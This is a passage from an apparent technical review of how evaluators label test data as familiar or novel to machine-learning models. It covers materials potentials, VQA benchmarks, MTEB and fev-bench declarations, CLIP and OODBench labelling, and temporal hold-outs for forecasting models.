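Novel structures can differ from the training data to different degrees. Suppose a model has trained on one crystal of nickel and aluminium in equal proportions, NiAl, and on no other compound of just those two elements. Hart and Pursley would put further test structures into three grades:

- New structure: NiAl with its atoms arranged differently.
- New composition: Ni₃Al, which combines the same elements in different proportions.
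- New chemical system: a compound of nickel and hafnium, if the model has trained on none.

For the eight models trained on OMat24, most novel structures are in the first grade, and 8–12% are in the second. For the five models trained without OMat24 or Alexandria, many are in the third. These grades are easier to interpret than a distance, because a chemist can tell from the label what is new. But the steps between grades may not be equally large. For example, Ni₃Al may be more like a model's training data than an unusual arrangement of NiAl is.

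Even the third grade is not fully out-of-domain, because the model has usually trained on each element in other compounds. Hart and Pursley say that structures absent from such large databases still nearly always resemble ones that are present, which makes a truly out-of-distribution test almost impossible to construct. In terms of the exam-question example, most of their novel structures would be at most moderately out-of-domain.

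### Errors on familiar and novel structures

Hart and Pursley compared each model's mean absolute error on familiar and novel structures, leaving out the few errors above 1,000 meV/atom. The eight models trained on OMat24 had errors of 16–29 meV/atom on familiar structures, and their errors on novel structures were larger by 5.3 meV/atom (eqV2) to 11.6 meV/atom (eSEN). MACE-MPA, which was trained on the Materials Project and part of Alexandria, had an error 15.6 meV/atom larger on novel structures. The other five models had errors 33–78 meV/atom larger, although they were also the least accurate models to begin with.

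The low errors on familiar structures are not by themselves evidence of skill. The same crystal can have slightly different energies in two DFT databases because their developers used different settings. By the same measure of error, AFLOW, Alexandria and a third database, OQMD, differ from one another by 16–30 meV/atom. A model that had perfectly memorised its training energies would therefore have about the same error as these models do on familiar structures.

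Some of the gap could arise because novel structures are harder to predict. The usual measure of a crystal's stability is its energy above the hull, the energy per atom it could release by separating into the most stable mixture of other phases. All 14 models make larger errors on less stable crystals, which are also less common in the training data. Alexandria and the Materials Project together contain 84% of the test structures within 25 meV/atom of the hull, but only 43% of those between 400 and 1,600 meV/atom above it.

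For example, suppose a model's error is 10 meV/atom on stable crystals and 30 on unstable ones, whether or not it has trained on them. If 80% of the familiar structures are stable but only 40% of the novel ones are, its average error will be 14 meV/atom on the familiar structures and 22 on the novel ones. The gap of 8 comes entirely from the difference in the share of stable crystals.

To remove this effect, Hart and Pursley divided the structures into groups by energy above the hull and number of elements. They computed the gap within each group and averaged the results, giving larger groups more weight. The table shows four of the models:

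| Model | Gap before matching (meV/atom) | Gap after matching (meV/atom) |
|---|---|---|
| eqV2 | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| UMA | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| eSEN | 11.6 | 10.3 |
| CHGNet | 78 | 43 |

For the eight models trained on OMat24, a gap of 4.3 to 11.0 meV/atom remained. Matching had a much larger effect on structures with a new composition in a known chemical system. Their gap fell from 12.3–22.1 to 2.9–10.4 meV/atom, because these structures tend to be especially unstable. An evaluator who compared the grades without matching would have attributed errors to the new compositions that came largely from instability.

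The results also depend on which properties are matched. For the five models trained without OMat24 or Alexandria, 60% of the familiar structures are pure elements. If structures are grouped only by energy above the hull, the comparison at high energies is mostly between elements and compounds, and CHGNet then appears to do better on novel structures than on familiar ones. Also grouping by number of elements corrects this. The remaining gaps for these models are less certain, and M3GNet's is no longer clearly different from zero when the mix of elements is also matched.

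The models' errors were higher on novel structures than on familiar ones, by only 0.5 to 3 meV/atom for crystals within 100 meV/atom of the hull, but by 6 to 20 meV/atom for those 400 meV/atom or more from it. Novelty therefore matters less in the search for new materials, where researchers care mostly about crystals close to the hull because very unstable ones can rarely be made.

### A limit on memorisation

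A gap that remains after matching could mean that the models memorised familiar crystals. Hart and Pursley tested this more directly with compounds from OQMD, some of which are in Alexandria but in none of the other training data. Four of the models had trained on Alexandria, and four had trained only on OMat24, which does not contain these compounds.

For each group of models, they measured how much lower the error was on compounds found only in Alexandria than on compounds in none of the training data. They then subtracted one group's reduction from the other's. Suppose the error fell from 20 on the compounds in none of the training data to 16 on the Alexandria compounds for models trained on Alexandria, and from 24 to 20 for the others. Both reductions would be 4, so the difference would be zero. This would mean the Alexandria compounds were easier, since the error fell just as much for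 models that had never seen them.

They made the comparison three times, each with a different method of matching the compounds' compositions. The differences were −1.4, −0.1 and −1.2 meV/atom, where a positive number would mean that training on the compounds helped. The three 95% confidence intervals reached at most 0.6 meV/atom, so Hart and Pursley conclude that any advantage is below 1 meV/atom. The method can detect a larger effect, since on compounds from the Materials Project, models trained only on that database improved by 5 to 15 meV/atom more than the models trained on OMat24 alone.

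This is good evidence that training on a compound in Alexandria did little to improve a model's prediction for it. The limit may be slightly too low, because the models were trained on only part of Alexandria, which probably didn't include some of the "seen" compounds. The limit also doesn't cover memorisation of OMat24, which the comparison group had trained on. The gap that remains after matching could instead come from more training data on similar crystals, or from differences in difficulty that stability and number of elements don't capture.

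### Near and far grades that are the same for every model

Some benchmarks grade their test sets once and use those grades for every model. In *FRAMES-VQA*, Huang, Maneechotesuwan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned PaliGemma, a Google model that takes images and text as input, to answer questions about images. They fine-tuned it on the VQAv2 dataset and used nine other datasets for out-of-distribution tests, grading six "near" and three "far".

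The terms "near" and "far" come from research on detecting unfamiliar inputs. Near data look similar to the training data but differ in meaning, while far data differ in both. In practice, Huang and colleagues classified a dataset as far if both its images and its text came from different sources than VQAv2's. The original definition fits some of the near datasets poorly. VQA-Rephrasings, for example, rewords questions without changing their meaning.

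The table gives PaliGemma's accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning of a small set of added parameters:

| Test set | What is different | Grade | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQAv2 validation | Nothing | In-domain | 86.29 |
| IV-VQA | An irrelevant object is missing from the image | Near | 94.43 |
| VQA-CP | The usual link between question type and answer | Near | 86.21 |
| VQA-Rephrasings | The wording of the question | Near | 78.90 |
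| VQA-CE | Common shortcuts give the wrong answer | Near | 71.73 |
| CV-VQA | A relevant object is missing from the image | Near | 69.36 |
| AdVQA | People wrote the questions to defeat a model | Near | 49.82 |
| OK-VQA | The question requires outside knowledge | Far | 48.30 |
| TextVQA | The question requires reading text in the image | Far | 42.08 |
| VizWiz | Users took the photographs, often of poor quality | Far | 22.92 |

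The average is 75.08% for the near datasets and 37.77% for the far ones, but both figures depend on which datasets are graded as near and which as far. If Huang and colleagues had graded AdVQA as far, the near average would have risen to 80.13% and the far average to 40.78%. The model would seem better at both grades even though its answers were the same. Both averages rise whenever an evaluator moves a dataset from near to far and its score lies between the two averages.

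The near grade also includes VQA-CE, which consists of 63,298 questions selected from VQAv2's validation set because they expose shortcuts. These questions are in-domain as part of the validation set but near out-of-distribution as a separate dataset. The selection creates the shift, so labelling questions individually would not reveal it.

Huang and colleagues also measured the shift with the Mahalanobis distance. For a test item with embedding z, it is

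S(z) = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

where μ is the mean of the training embeddings and Σ is their covariance matrix, which describes how widely they spread in each direction. If the embeddings were single numbers with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, an item at 16 would have a distance of 3. They average this over all items in a test set. One weakness is that an item at the mean always gets a distance of zero, even if the training data forms two clusters with nothing between them.

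The study computed these distances with embeddings from several models, including differently fine-tuned versions of PaliGemma, so the distance can change with the model. The near and far grades, which compare each test set with VQAv2 and leave out pre-training data, are the same for every model. This is reasonable because the study mainly compares methods of fine-tuning the same pre-trained model, but the grades would not suit a comparison of models with different pre-training corpora.

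### Leaderboards based on declared training data

Public leaderboards compare too many models for their maintainers to search each corpus, and many corpora are not public. They therefore mostly rely on what developers declare. The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) ranks models that turn text into embeddings. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how it summarises a model's declared training data in a "zero-shot score":

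z = 1 − n_train / n_total

Here n_total is the number of datasets in the benchmark, and n_train is the number the model trained on. A model that trained on 2 of 40 datasets has a score of 95%. Training on a dataset usually means using its training portion, which makes the test portion in-domain without putting the test items in the training data.

Chung and colleagues call the score a coarse estimate of how in-domain the benchmark is for a model. It reduces a column of the label table to one number, so a user interested in legal search can't tell from it whether the model trained on the legal datasets. It also treats every dataset not labelled as training data as equally unfamiliar. A model could have a score of 100% after training on a collection very similar to one of the test sets, or on a copy of it under another name.

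The leaderboard at first showed only models with a zero-shot score of 100% or with unknown training data. Users objected that this penalised honesty, because a developer who admitted to training on one benchmark dataset disappeared from the default ranking, while one who disclosed nothing stayed in it. The maintainers dropped the filter and now show the zero-shot information as context for the benchmark scores.

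In *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, Frank and Afli (2026) had a language model rewrite test texts, for instance by paraphrasing, lengthening or translating them, and measured how far the scores fell. They used MTEB's records to label each pairing of 11 models with 19 English datasets. Of the 209 pairs, they labelled 157 as zero-shot, 33 as not zero-shot and 19 as unknown.

If training on a dataset had mainly taught models its exact wording, rewriting should lower their scores more on that dataset. Scores fell by an average of 8.84 points for the zero-shot pairs and 8.35 points for the others, so there is no sign of this. This is weak evidence, though, because the two groups contain different models and datasets. Frank and Afli add that the records cover only known overlap with the benchmark and can't rule out undocumented fine-tuning or exposure during pre-training.

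The comparison leaves out the unknown pairs, which is better than guessing but leaves some uncertainty about how common overlap is. Known overlap affects 33 of the 209 English pairs, or 16%. If all the unknown pairs also overlapped, the share would be 25%. The unknown pairs may not be a random sample either. There are 19 on the 19 English datasets and 13 on the 13 multilingual ones, as we would expect if a single model in both tests had no declared training data. In the multilingual test, 103 of the 117 pairs were zero-shot and 13 were unknown, which leaves only one known overlap, too few for a useful comparison.

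When developers present their own models, they sometimes exclude competing models trained on too much of the benchmark's data. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Google embedding model with 308 million parameters and compared it with other leading models under 500 million. Its main chart leaves out models trained on more than 25% of the MTEB data, to reduce the effect of overfitting to the benchmark.

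Such a rule removes the most heavily exposed models but treats the rest alike. Suppose two models are equally good, but one trained on a quarter of the benchmark's datasets and gained 8 points on each as a result. Its average would be 2 points higher and it would stay in the chart, although training on one more dataset would have removed it. A difference of 2 points is not trivial, since Schechter Vera and colleagues combined several versions of their own model to gain 0.8 points on the multilingual benchmark.

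### Replacing scores on overlapping tasks

*fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) is a forecasting benchmark with 100 tasks from 96 public datasets. Anyone submitting a pre-trained model must declare, for each task, whether the model was trained on any part of the dataset. Using only the earlier portion, which is meant for training, still counts as overlap, because the model has then already seen the series it has to forecast.

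When a developer declares that a model's training data overlaps with a task, Shchur and colleagues replace the model's score on that task with Chronos-Bolt's. When the benchmark was released, Chronos-Bolt was the strongest of the models that forecast each series separately and had not trained on any of the benchmark's data. They considered removing the overlapping tasks instead, but removing them only for the affected model would mean that models were scored on different tasks, and removing them for every model would shrink the benchmark as new models arrived.

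The declared overlap was 28 tasks for Moirai-2.0, 10 for TimesFM-2.5, 8 each for FlowState and Toto-1.0, 1 for TiRex, and none for Chronos-2. To check the effect of substitution, Shchur and colleagues left out Moirai-2.0 and removed the 10 tasks that overlapped with any other model's training data. The ranking of the remaining models did not change.

Substitution moves every affected model's result towards Chronos-Bolt's. Suppose a model's errors are 10% lower than Chronos-Bolt's on every task. If Chronos-Bolt's scores replace the model's own on 28 of the 100 tasks, its average error will be only 7.3% lower (fev-bench uses the geometric mean, and 0.9 to the power of 0.72 is 0.927). A model worse than Chronos-Bolt would benefit. A developer who declared overlap on all 100 tasks would get Chronos-Bolt's scores, although readers could easily see why from the published share of overlapping tasks.

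The result also depends on what counts as the same dataset. fev-bench does not count training on a version of the data with a different time interval as overlap. But a daily total is the sum of 24 hourly values, so a model trained on hourly electricity demand has seen all the information in the daily series for the same period. A stricter rule would label that pair as overlapping. Evaluators with different rules can therefore mean different things when they call a model zero-shot on a task.

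### The incentive to declare too little

All of these rules give developers some reason to declare less overlap than there is. With fev-bench, a developer who hides overlap on a task keeps a score that training on the data may have improved, instead of having it replaced with Chronos-Bolt's. Developers of strong models have the most reason to hide overlap, because the replacement lowers their scores the most. Shchur and colleagues chose this penalty partly because it is mild. They wanted to discourage training on the benchmark's data without deterring honest disclosure.

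MTEB's original filter was much harsher, because declaring a single dataset could hide a model. An exclusion threshold like the one in the EmbeddingGemma chart doesn't affect most developers, but it gives those just above it a strong reason to leave a dataset off their list. Showing the zero-shot score next to the results, as MTEB does now, penalizes an honest developer less than either the filter or the threshold.

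How a leaderboard treats "unknown" pairs of model and dataset matters as much as how it penalizes overlap. If it treats them as zero-shot, a developer whose model trained on the test datasets does best by disclosing nothing. If it treats them as overlapping, developers benefit from disclosing their data, but models with private corpora get no credit for datasets they never trained on. Showing unknown pairs as a separate group avoids both assumptions, though users may still read a high score with no label beside it as a sign of ability.

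Developers can also under-declare their training data by accident. Meyer and colleagues traced forecasting datasets and found that people republish the same data under new names and at new scales, so a developer can fail to recognise a benchmark dataset in the training data. Shchur and colleagues still see declarations as the only practical option for a public benchmark today, because automatic detection of training data remains unsolved. They point out that developers of open-weight forecasting models already publish the necessary information. Outsiders can check a published list of training datasets against the benchmark, but they can't easily tell whether the list is complete.

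## Labels taken from the model's own responses

If a pre-training corpus is closed, or too large to search for every test item, evaluators can use a pre-trained model's responses to label test data as familiar or unfamiliar. They give the model each item, compute a score from its response, and call the item familiar if the score passes a cut-off. This resembles using the loss to guess whether a particular item was in the training data, but the goal is to determine whether the model has learned that kind of item well. The main weakness is that a model can respond poorly to an item for reasons unrelated to its training data.

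### How well an image matches its class name

Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, applied this idea to five DomainBed datasets. They asked whether the fine-tuning methods compared on DomainBed are improving, or whether scores rise because the methods start from better pre-trained models. All the methods in their main comparison started from a version of CLIP pre-trained on 400 million captioned images from LAION. They tested each method by leaving out one domain at a time.

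CLIP learns to give an image and its caption similar embeddings. To measure how well it had learned a test image I, the researchers embedded the image and a text T containing the correct class name, such as "A photo of a dog". The alignment score is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings:

alignment(I, T) = (f(I) · g(T)) / (‖f(I)‖ ‖g(T)‖)

where f and g are CLIP's image and text encoders. The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It ignores the other classes, so a high score doesn't guarantee a correct answer. If a photograph of a coyote scores 0.25 with "coyote" and 0.27 with "dog", CLIP will call it a dog.

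The researchers computed the scores before any fine-tuning and sorted the images as follows:

| Alignment score | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.15 | Discarded | Many of the images have wrong labels |
| 0.15 to 0.21 | Out-of-pretraining | CLIP has learned the match poorly |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | In-pretraining | CLIP has learned the match well |
| Above 0.40 | Discarded | The image often contains the class name as text, which CLIP can read |

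They chose a cut-off of 0.21 because accuracy after fine-tuning began to rise noticeably at about that score. They call this choice "somewhat subjective" and have published the individual scores so that others can use a different cut-off.

The lower filter discards many correctly labelled images and misses some wrong labels. In VLCS, a collection of photographs from four older datasets, it removed 12.4% of the images, although no more than a third of those sampled from any range below 0.15 had wrong labels. Most of the discarded images therefore had correct labels that CLIP matched badly to the image. In TerraIncognita, which contains wildlife photographs from camera traps, 23% of the images sampled between 0.15 and 0.20, which the filter kept, had wrong labels.

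### Visual similarity to the corpus

Because LAION is public, Teterwak and colleagues could also compare the test images with it directly. For each test image, they looked for the LAION image with the most similar embedding. Mayilvahanan and colleagues had found that this similarity strongly predicted CLIP's accuracy without fine-tuning, but Teterwak and colleagues found only a weak relation after fine-tuning. When they split the datasets at a similarity of 0.86, accuracy averaged 76.2% on the more similar images and 69.9% on the others. On VLCS, accuracy was higher on the less similar images (77.4% against 74.8%).

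With the alignment score, the gap between the two parts was 24 to 29 points for every method. The two gaps aren't strictly comparable, because the cut-offs may separate different shares of the images. But alignment was also the better predictor across the whole range of scores.

A likely explanation is that a similar training image helps only if its caption connects it with the class. A photograph of a mug captioned "Monday morning" teaches CLIP little about the word "mug". The researchers also found exact copies of some test images in LAION. An image could therefore be in the corpus and still count as out-of-pretraining, so the label describes what the model learned, not what its training data contained.

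### Accuracy on the two parts

The table shows average accuracy over the five datasets. MIRO keeps the model's internal features close to the original CLIP's, MPA averages the model's parameters over the course of training, and CLIPood keeps both parameters and outputs close to the original's. The researchers trained the oracle on 80% of the images from every domain, including the test domain, and tested it on the rest.

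| Method | In-pretraining (%) | Out-of-pretraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0 | 48.1 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.1 | 47.0 |
| MPA | 79.8 | 53.0 |
| MIRO | 81.7 | 52.4 |
| MIRO and MPA together | 84.1 | 57.2 |
| CLIPood | 84.7 | 57.1 |
| Oracle | 91.0 | 75.8 |

Seven other methods and combinations scored between 70.6% and 83.6% on the in-pretraining part and between 45.8% and 55.3% on the out-of-pretraining part. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mainly rely on what the model learned in pretraining and fail to learn new, general features from the fine-tuning data.

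The comparison with the original CLIP only partly supports this. CLIPood scored 5.7 points higher than CLIP on the in-pretraining part and 9.0 points higher on the out-of-pretraining part. On PACS, it corrected 70 of CLIP's 211 in-pretraining errors (33%) and 62 of its 160 out-of-pretraining errors (39%). So fine-tuning helped at least as much on the poorly aligned images, and CLIPood's low scores on them partly reflect CLIP's low scores before fine-tuning.

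TerraIncognita is better evidence for their conclusion. CLIP without fine-tuning classified only 4.5% of its out-of-pretraining images correctly. The best method reached 24.9% after training on other cameras, while the oracle reached 83.2%. The oracle's score shows that a model can learn to classify these images, but the methods learned little about them from photographs taken elsewhere.

### Two models that vote on each object

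*OODBench*, published in February 2026, is a test for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Many of these models have private training data. *OODBench* labels each pair of an image and an object in it as in-domain or out-of-domain, so the same street photograph could be in-domain for a car and out-of-domain for a handbag at its edge. Its everyday images come from COCO and LVIS, and its driving scenes come from nuScenes and Cityscapes.

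Two models did the sorting: CLIP and BLIP-2, which also learned to match images with text. For each pair, the procedure has four steps:

1. The model scores how well the image matches every category in the dataset (80 categories for COCO).
2. The program ignores the other objects known to be in the image, so that they don't compete with the one under test.
3. It converts the remaining scores into probabilities that sum to 1.
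4. It flags the pair if a category absent from the image has a higher probability than the object, or if the object's probability is below 0.05.

Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog. To test "cat", the program ignores "dog". If "cat" then gets a probability of 0.3 and "rabbit" gets 0.4, the program flags the pair.

Pairs flagged by only one model form the "simple" out-of-distribution set, and those flagged by both form the "hard" set. Random pairs that neither model flagged form the in-distribution set. People checked samples of the results. The benchmark has about 22,000 simple and 18,000 hard questions. Each pair appears in two questions, one on whether the image contains the object and one on whether it does not, so a model that always answers "yes" scores 50%.

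| Model | In-distribution (%) | Simple (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91.95 | 73.37 | 65.13 |
| Gemini | 91.12 | 71.78 | 63.54 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 92.73 | 68.65 | 66.26 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.67 | 73.01 | 66.77 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.35 | 64.65 | 68.70 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 91.66 | 72.37 | 58.49 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.79 | 64.54 | 63.22 |

All ten models tested scored 22 to 33 points lower on the hard set than on the in-distribution set. Qwen2.5-VL scored higher on the hard set than on the simple one, so the order of those two sets is less consistent. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these scores don't describe current models.

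The object categories are common. The developers define an object as out-of-distribution if it is neither the main subject of the image nor related to it, or if it has an unusual form. A handbag at the edge of a street scene meets this definition even if the model was trained on many pictures of handbags.

### Perplexity against a Wikipedia baseline

Perplexity is an older signal of how familiar a text is to a language model. It is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to the text's tokens. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. An evaluator needs a baseline to interpret this number, such as the model's perplexity on text known to be in its training data.

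Waldis and Gurevych (2023), in *Bridging Topic, Domain, and Language Shifts*, made this comparison for eleven classification tasks, most of them about arguments and opinions. They used BERT, an early language model that fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. Ordinary perplexity doesn't suit such a model, because it predicts each token only from the ones before it. For pseudo-perplexity, the evaluator hides each of the m tokens in turn and has the model predict it from all the others:

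pseudo-perplexity = exp(−(1/m) · Σ log p(xₜ | all other tokens))

Waldis and Gurevych computed the average loss, the quantity inside the exponential, for 500 items from each task and for 500 samples of Wikipedia, a major part of BERT's pre-training corpus. Most tasks differed noticeably from Wikipedia. The exceptions were a task that uses Wikipedia sentences and x-stance, a collection of comments for or against a position in German, French and Italian. They consider the comments close to Wikipedia in genre.

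Similarity to Wikipedia did not make generalisation easier. Product reviews differed from Wikipedia, yet BERT's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was only 1.1 points lower on withheld product groups than on a random split. On x-stance, the score was 5.6 points lower on withheld languages. Perplexity compares the test data with the pre-training corpus, but the gaps in F1 also depend on how the test data differs from the fine-tuning set.

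A perplexity label also applies only to the model that produced it. A text's perplexity under BERT is not evidence of whether ChatGPT was trained on that text. Waldis and Gurevych, who also tested ChatGPT, warned that its training corpus probably covered topics such as nuclear energy and might contain some of the test datasets word for word.

### The circularity objection

Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and an evaluator labels the other 200 "out-of-domain". Accuracy will be 100% in-domain and 0% out-of-domain, even if all the questions came from one source that the training data covered evenly. If "out-of-domain" means "poorly handled by the model", low out-of-domain scores follow from the definition.

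Real labels are less extreme, but the alignment score and OODBench are open to this objection because they use the correct answer to compute the label. The objection applies less to perplexity, which an evaluator can compute from the question alone. However, perplexity, like the loss, is also low for easy text.

An image can get a low alignment score without being unfamiliar. Teterwak and colleagues found that, in four of the five datasets, alignment was lower when the object was smaller. In one part of VLCS, the out-of-pretraining pictures of cars often showed historical architecture with a car somewhere in the scene. A car like that is hard to recognise even if the model has trained on many street scenes.

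The oracle's results give a rough idea of how much this matters. Although the oracle was trained on the test domain, its accuracy was 15.2 points lower on the out-of-pretraining part, while CLIPood's was 27.6 points lower. More than half of CLIPood's drop therefore also occurs in a model trained on the domain. The other 12 points are better evidence of a failure to generalise. The comparison doesn't fully separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, because the oracle was also fine-tuned from a pre-trained model and may have inherited some of its gaps.

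One reply is to label the data with one model and test another. Teterwak and colleagues kept the labels from their version of CLIP and fine-tuned DINOv2, a model pre-trained on images without captions. On OfficeHome, a dataset of household and office objects, DINOv2 scored 87.4% on the in-pretraining part and 58.9% on the out-of-pretraining part, close to CLIP's 90.7% and 60.0% with the same method. OODBench also tried labeling with two other image-text models in place of CLIP and BLIP-2, and accuracy on COCO changed by at most 2.2 points for the four models tested. Sharing an image encoder with CLIP doesn't explain the drops in accuracy. LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL, which OODBench lists as using CLIP encoders, dropped 22 and 24 points on the hard set, while InternVL2.5, which has its own encoder, dropped 33.

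This reply answers the objection that the labels only record one model's accidental errors, but the items could still be hard for every model. DINOv2's results make this more plausible, because a model pre-trained without captions can't have learned the captions badly, although Teterwak and colleagues attribute the similarity to similar pre-training data. Also, the more the scoring model differs from the tested one, the less can be inferred from the label about the tested model's own training.

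To address difficulty, OODBench compares its hard set with images that were difficult for an object detector. Only 206 of the 5,079 hard pairs from COCO (4%) were also among the detector's difficult examples. The two methods therefore select mostly different items, but the hard pairs could still be difficult in another way, for instance because the objects are peripheral.

Elsewhere the developers treat low scores as evidence that the labels are right. They tried one to four scoring models and chose two, partly because the tested models generally did worst on the resulting data. They also argue that the data is out-of-distribution for GPT-4o and Gemini because the accuracy of these models fell about as much as that of open models. A harder in-distribution test would give the same result, so this argument is circular.

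**Fixing the labels before adaptation.** Teterwak and colleagues measured alignment before fine-tuning and accuracy afterwards. The labels therefore don't guarantee a low score after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning could have corrected the errors. The oracle on TerraIncognita shows that large corrections are possible. Measuring in this order is a good defence of claims about what fine-tuning adds, although the researchers weakened it slightly by using accuracy after fine-tuning to choose the cut-off. The order of measurement does not provide evidence that the corpus lacked the images.

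**Checking the labels against an open corpus.** Only this reply tests whether the model's training data lacked the material. For the alignment score, similarity to LAION predicted accuracy only weakly, which counts against the name "out-of-pretraining". OODBench used a different check on 50 models with published lists of training data. It applied its sorting procedure to COCO's training images and, for each object flagged in an image, searched each model's training data for any caption, question or other annotation that mentioned the object in that image. When up to 5% of the flagged pairs were allowed to have such a mention, 49 models passed, but only 27 passed when the limit was 2%.

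The check shows that the models had seldom been trained on text mentioning that object in that image. They may still have trained on many similar objects in other images, so the check doesn't establish that this kind of data was absent from their training. Interpreting the 5% also requires the rate for unflagged pairs, which could be low too if annotations seldom mention background objects. The 50 models come from only 14 entries in the developers' list of model families, and many are versions of one another, so their results amount to far fewer than 50 independent confirmations.

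Checking labels taken from a model's responses requires access to its training corpus, and an evaluator with that access can often label the test data directly from the corpus. The most useful compromise is to test the labelling method on models with open corpora before applying it to models with closed ones, though this assumes that both learned from similar data.

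## Test data recorded after the model was trained

A test set of observations recorded after a model's release rules out direct leakage, even if the training corpus is closed. Researchers call this a temporal hold-out. Unlike a split by year within one dataset, it rules out leakage from pre-training as well as fine-tuning.

A test period that starts after all the training data end also prevents indirect leakage. For example, Meyer and colleagues point out that a model trained on a German share index through the COVID-19 crash has an unfair advantage in forecasting an American index for the same weeks.

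### Choosing the dates

An evaluator can use test data recorded after the model's cut-off, which is the date of the newest data in its training corpus, or after its release. The cut-off is earlier and so leaves more test data, but the test then depends on the developer's declared date, which outsiders usually can't check. For a model with a declared cut-off at the end of June 2024 and a release at the end of December, using the cut-off adds six months of test data. A single cut-off may also not fit every data source. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (Thomas, Block and Goldblum, 2026) cites earlier evidence that a model's effective cut-off varies widely from one source to another.

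When several models are compared, the test period has to start after the newest one was trained, and it has to start later still if a newer model is added. This limits the available test data. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, who started their forecasts on 1 January 2026, could test monthly forecasts only eight months ahead instead of the usual 18, because only eight complete months had passed. They published programs that download the data from the original sources rather than publishing a fixed file, which developers could use to train the next generation of models.

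The test observations must have been made, not just published, after the model was trained. Measurements from 2019 could already be in the training data, even if the dataset containing them was released in 2026.

### Thirteen forecasters on data from 2026

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared six pre-trained models with seven other methods. The pre-trained models were three versions of Chronos, two of TimesFM (2.5 and 3) and Moirai-2.0. The other methods were three machine learning models trained separately on each group of series and four classical statistical methods. The simplest classical method, the seasonal naive forecast, repeats the last observed cycle, such as the past week. Each method received the data up to the end of 2025 and forecast the next 14 days, 13 weeks, 8 months or 48 hours.

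They measured error by the mean absolute scaled error (MASE):

MASE = (average |yₜ − ŷₜ| over the forecast) / (average |yₜ − yₜ₋ₘ| over the history)

Here yₜ is the true value, ŷₜ is the forecast and m is the length of a cycle, for example 7 for daily data. A MASE below 1 means that the forecast's average error was smaller than the series' average change from one cycle to the next. The table gives the lowest MASE of each kind of method:

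| Group | Series | Pre-trained | Classical | Trained on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views, daily | 500 | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 |
| Wikipedia page views, weekly | 500 | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 |
| Wikipedia page views, monthly | 500 | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 |
| Weather, hourly | 300 | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 |
| Air quality, hourly | 379 | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 |
| Danish electricity, hourly | 46 | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 |
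| Exchange rates, daily | 29 | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 |

The winner in each group was the method with the best average rank across the group's series. Average errors can be misleading here. One Danish hydropower series, which was almost always zero, raised two models' average error on the electricity group about a millionfold before it was excluded. The ranks led to the same conclusion with and without that series.

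Pre-trained models ranked highest in the first five groups. Theta, a classical method, ranked highest on electricity, although the best pre-trained models were not clearly worse. On exchange rates, the test found no significant difference between any of the thirteen methods, including the seasonal naive forecast.

The advantage over classical methods was largest on weekly page views, where the error was 28% lower. A neural network trained on the group (N-BEATS) came within 5% of the best pre-trained model on weather and within 1% on air quality, so pre-training added little there. The electricity result is weak evidence about electricity in general because it comes from 46 series in one country over 48 hours, New Year's Day and the day after.

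The two researchers first tested whether seasonality or irregularity in the series explained where pre-training helped, and neither did. Weather was the most seasonal group but had a moderate gain, while weekly page views had the largest gain and no measurable seasonality. Exchange rates and daily page views were equally irregular, but only daily page views showed a gain.

The study's protocol incorrectly states that every model was published before 1 January 2026. Jain and Sen (2026), in *TimesFM-3*, announced that model on 31 August 2026, after the test periods had ended. Its release date therefore can't rule out leakage, and the case against leakage depends on the developers' account of its training data. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026) reports that the corpus contains page views up to November 2023, Google search data up to the end of 2022, the pre-training collection of the GIFT-Eval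 benchmark, and synthetic series, which makes leakage unlikely. Leaving the model out would change little, because TimesFM-2.5, released in September 2025, had the lowest error of the remaining models on daily and weekly page views.

### Familiarity with Wikipedia

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi think the gains depend on what the models trained on. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (2023), which introduced TimesFM, lists the contents of the model's first corpus. About 374 billion of the 381 billion data points (98%) are Wikipedia page views from 2012 to 2023. Page views made up a smaller share of the training samples, because 20% of the samples were synthetic. The 2026 page views are new, but they are the same kind of data at the same daily, weekly and monthly intervals.

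Another possibility is that every pre-trained model does well on page views. To check this, the researchers compared TimesFM with Chronos on the same series, ranking the six pre-trained models from 1 (best) to 6. Difficulty that affects all models equally doesn't change these ranks. Suppose TimesFM and Chronos have errors of 0.4 and 0.5 on a quiet page, and 4 and 5 on a page with a sudden burst of visits. The errors are ten times larger on the second page, but TimesFM is ahead on both, so the ranks are the same.

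On average, the TimesFM models ranked 0.53 places better than the Chronos models on page views, but only 0.09 places better on the other four domains. We would expect this if training on data from a domain still helps when the test data are new.

The comparison doesn't control for everything, though. If TimesFM's design suited series with sudden bursts, it would rank better on page views whatever it had trained on. The researchers accept that they have found an association and haven't demonstrated a cause. The effect is also small, with a rank-biserial correlation of magnitude 0.13. If we picked one page-view series and one other series at random, TimesFM's lead would be larger on the page views about 56% of the time. The difference is highly significant across the 2,254 series (p < 0.00001), but only one domain matches the training corpus, and testing more series from that domain wouldn't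 show whether the pattern holds for others.

The study's average ranks among all thirteen methods allow a comparison by group. The table shows how many places better the two TimesFM models ranked than the three Chronos models:

| Group | TimesFM's lead (places) |
|---|---|
| Page views, daily | 1.3 |
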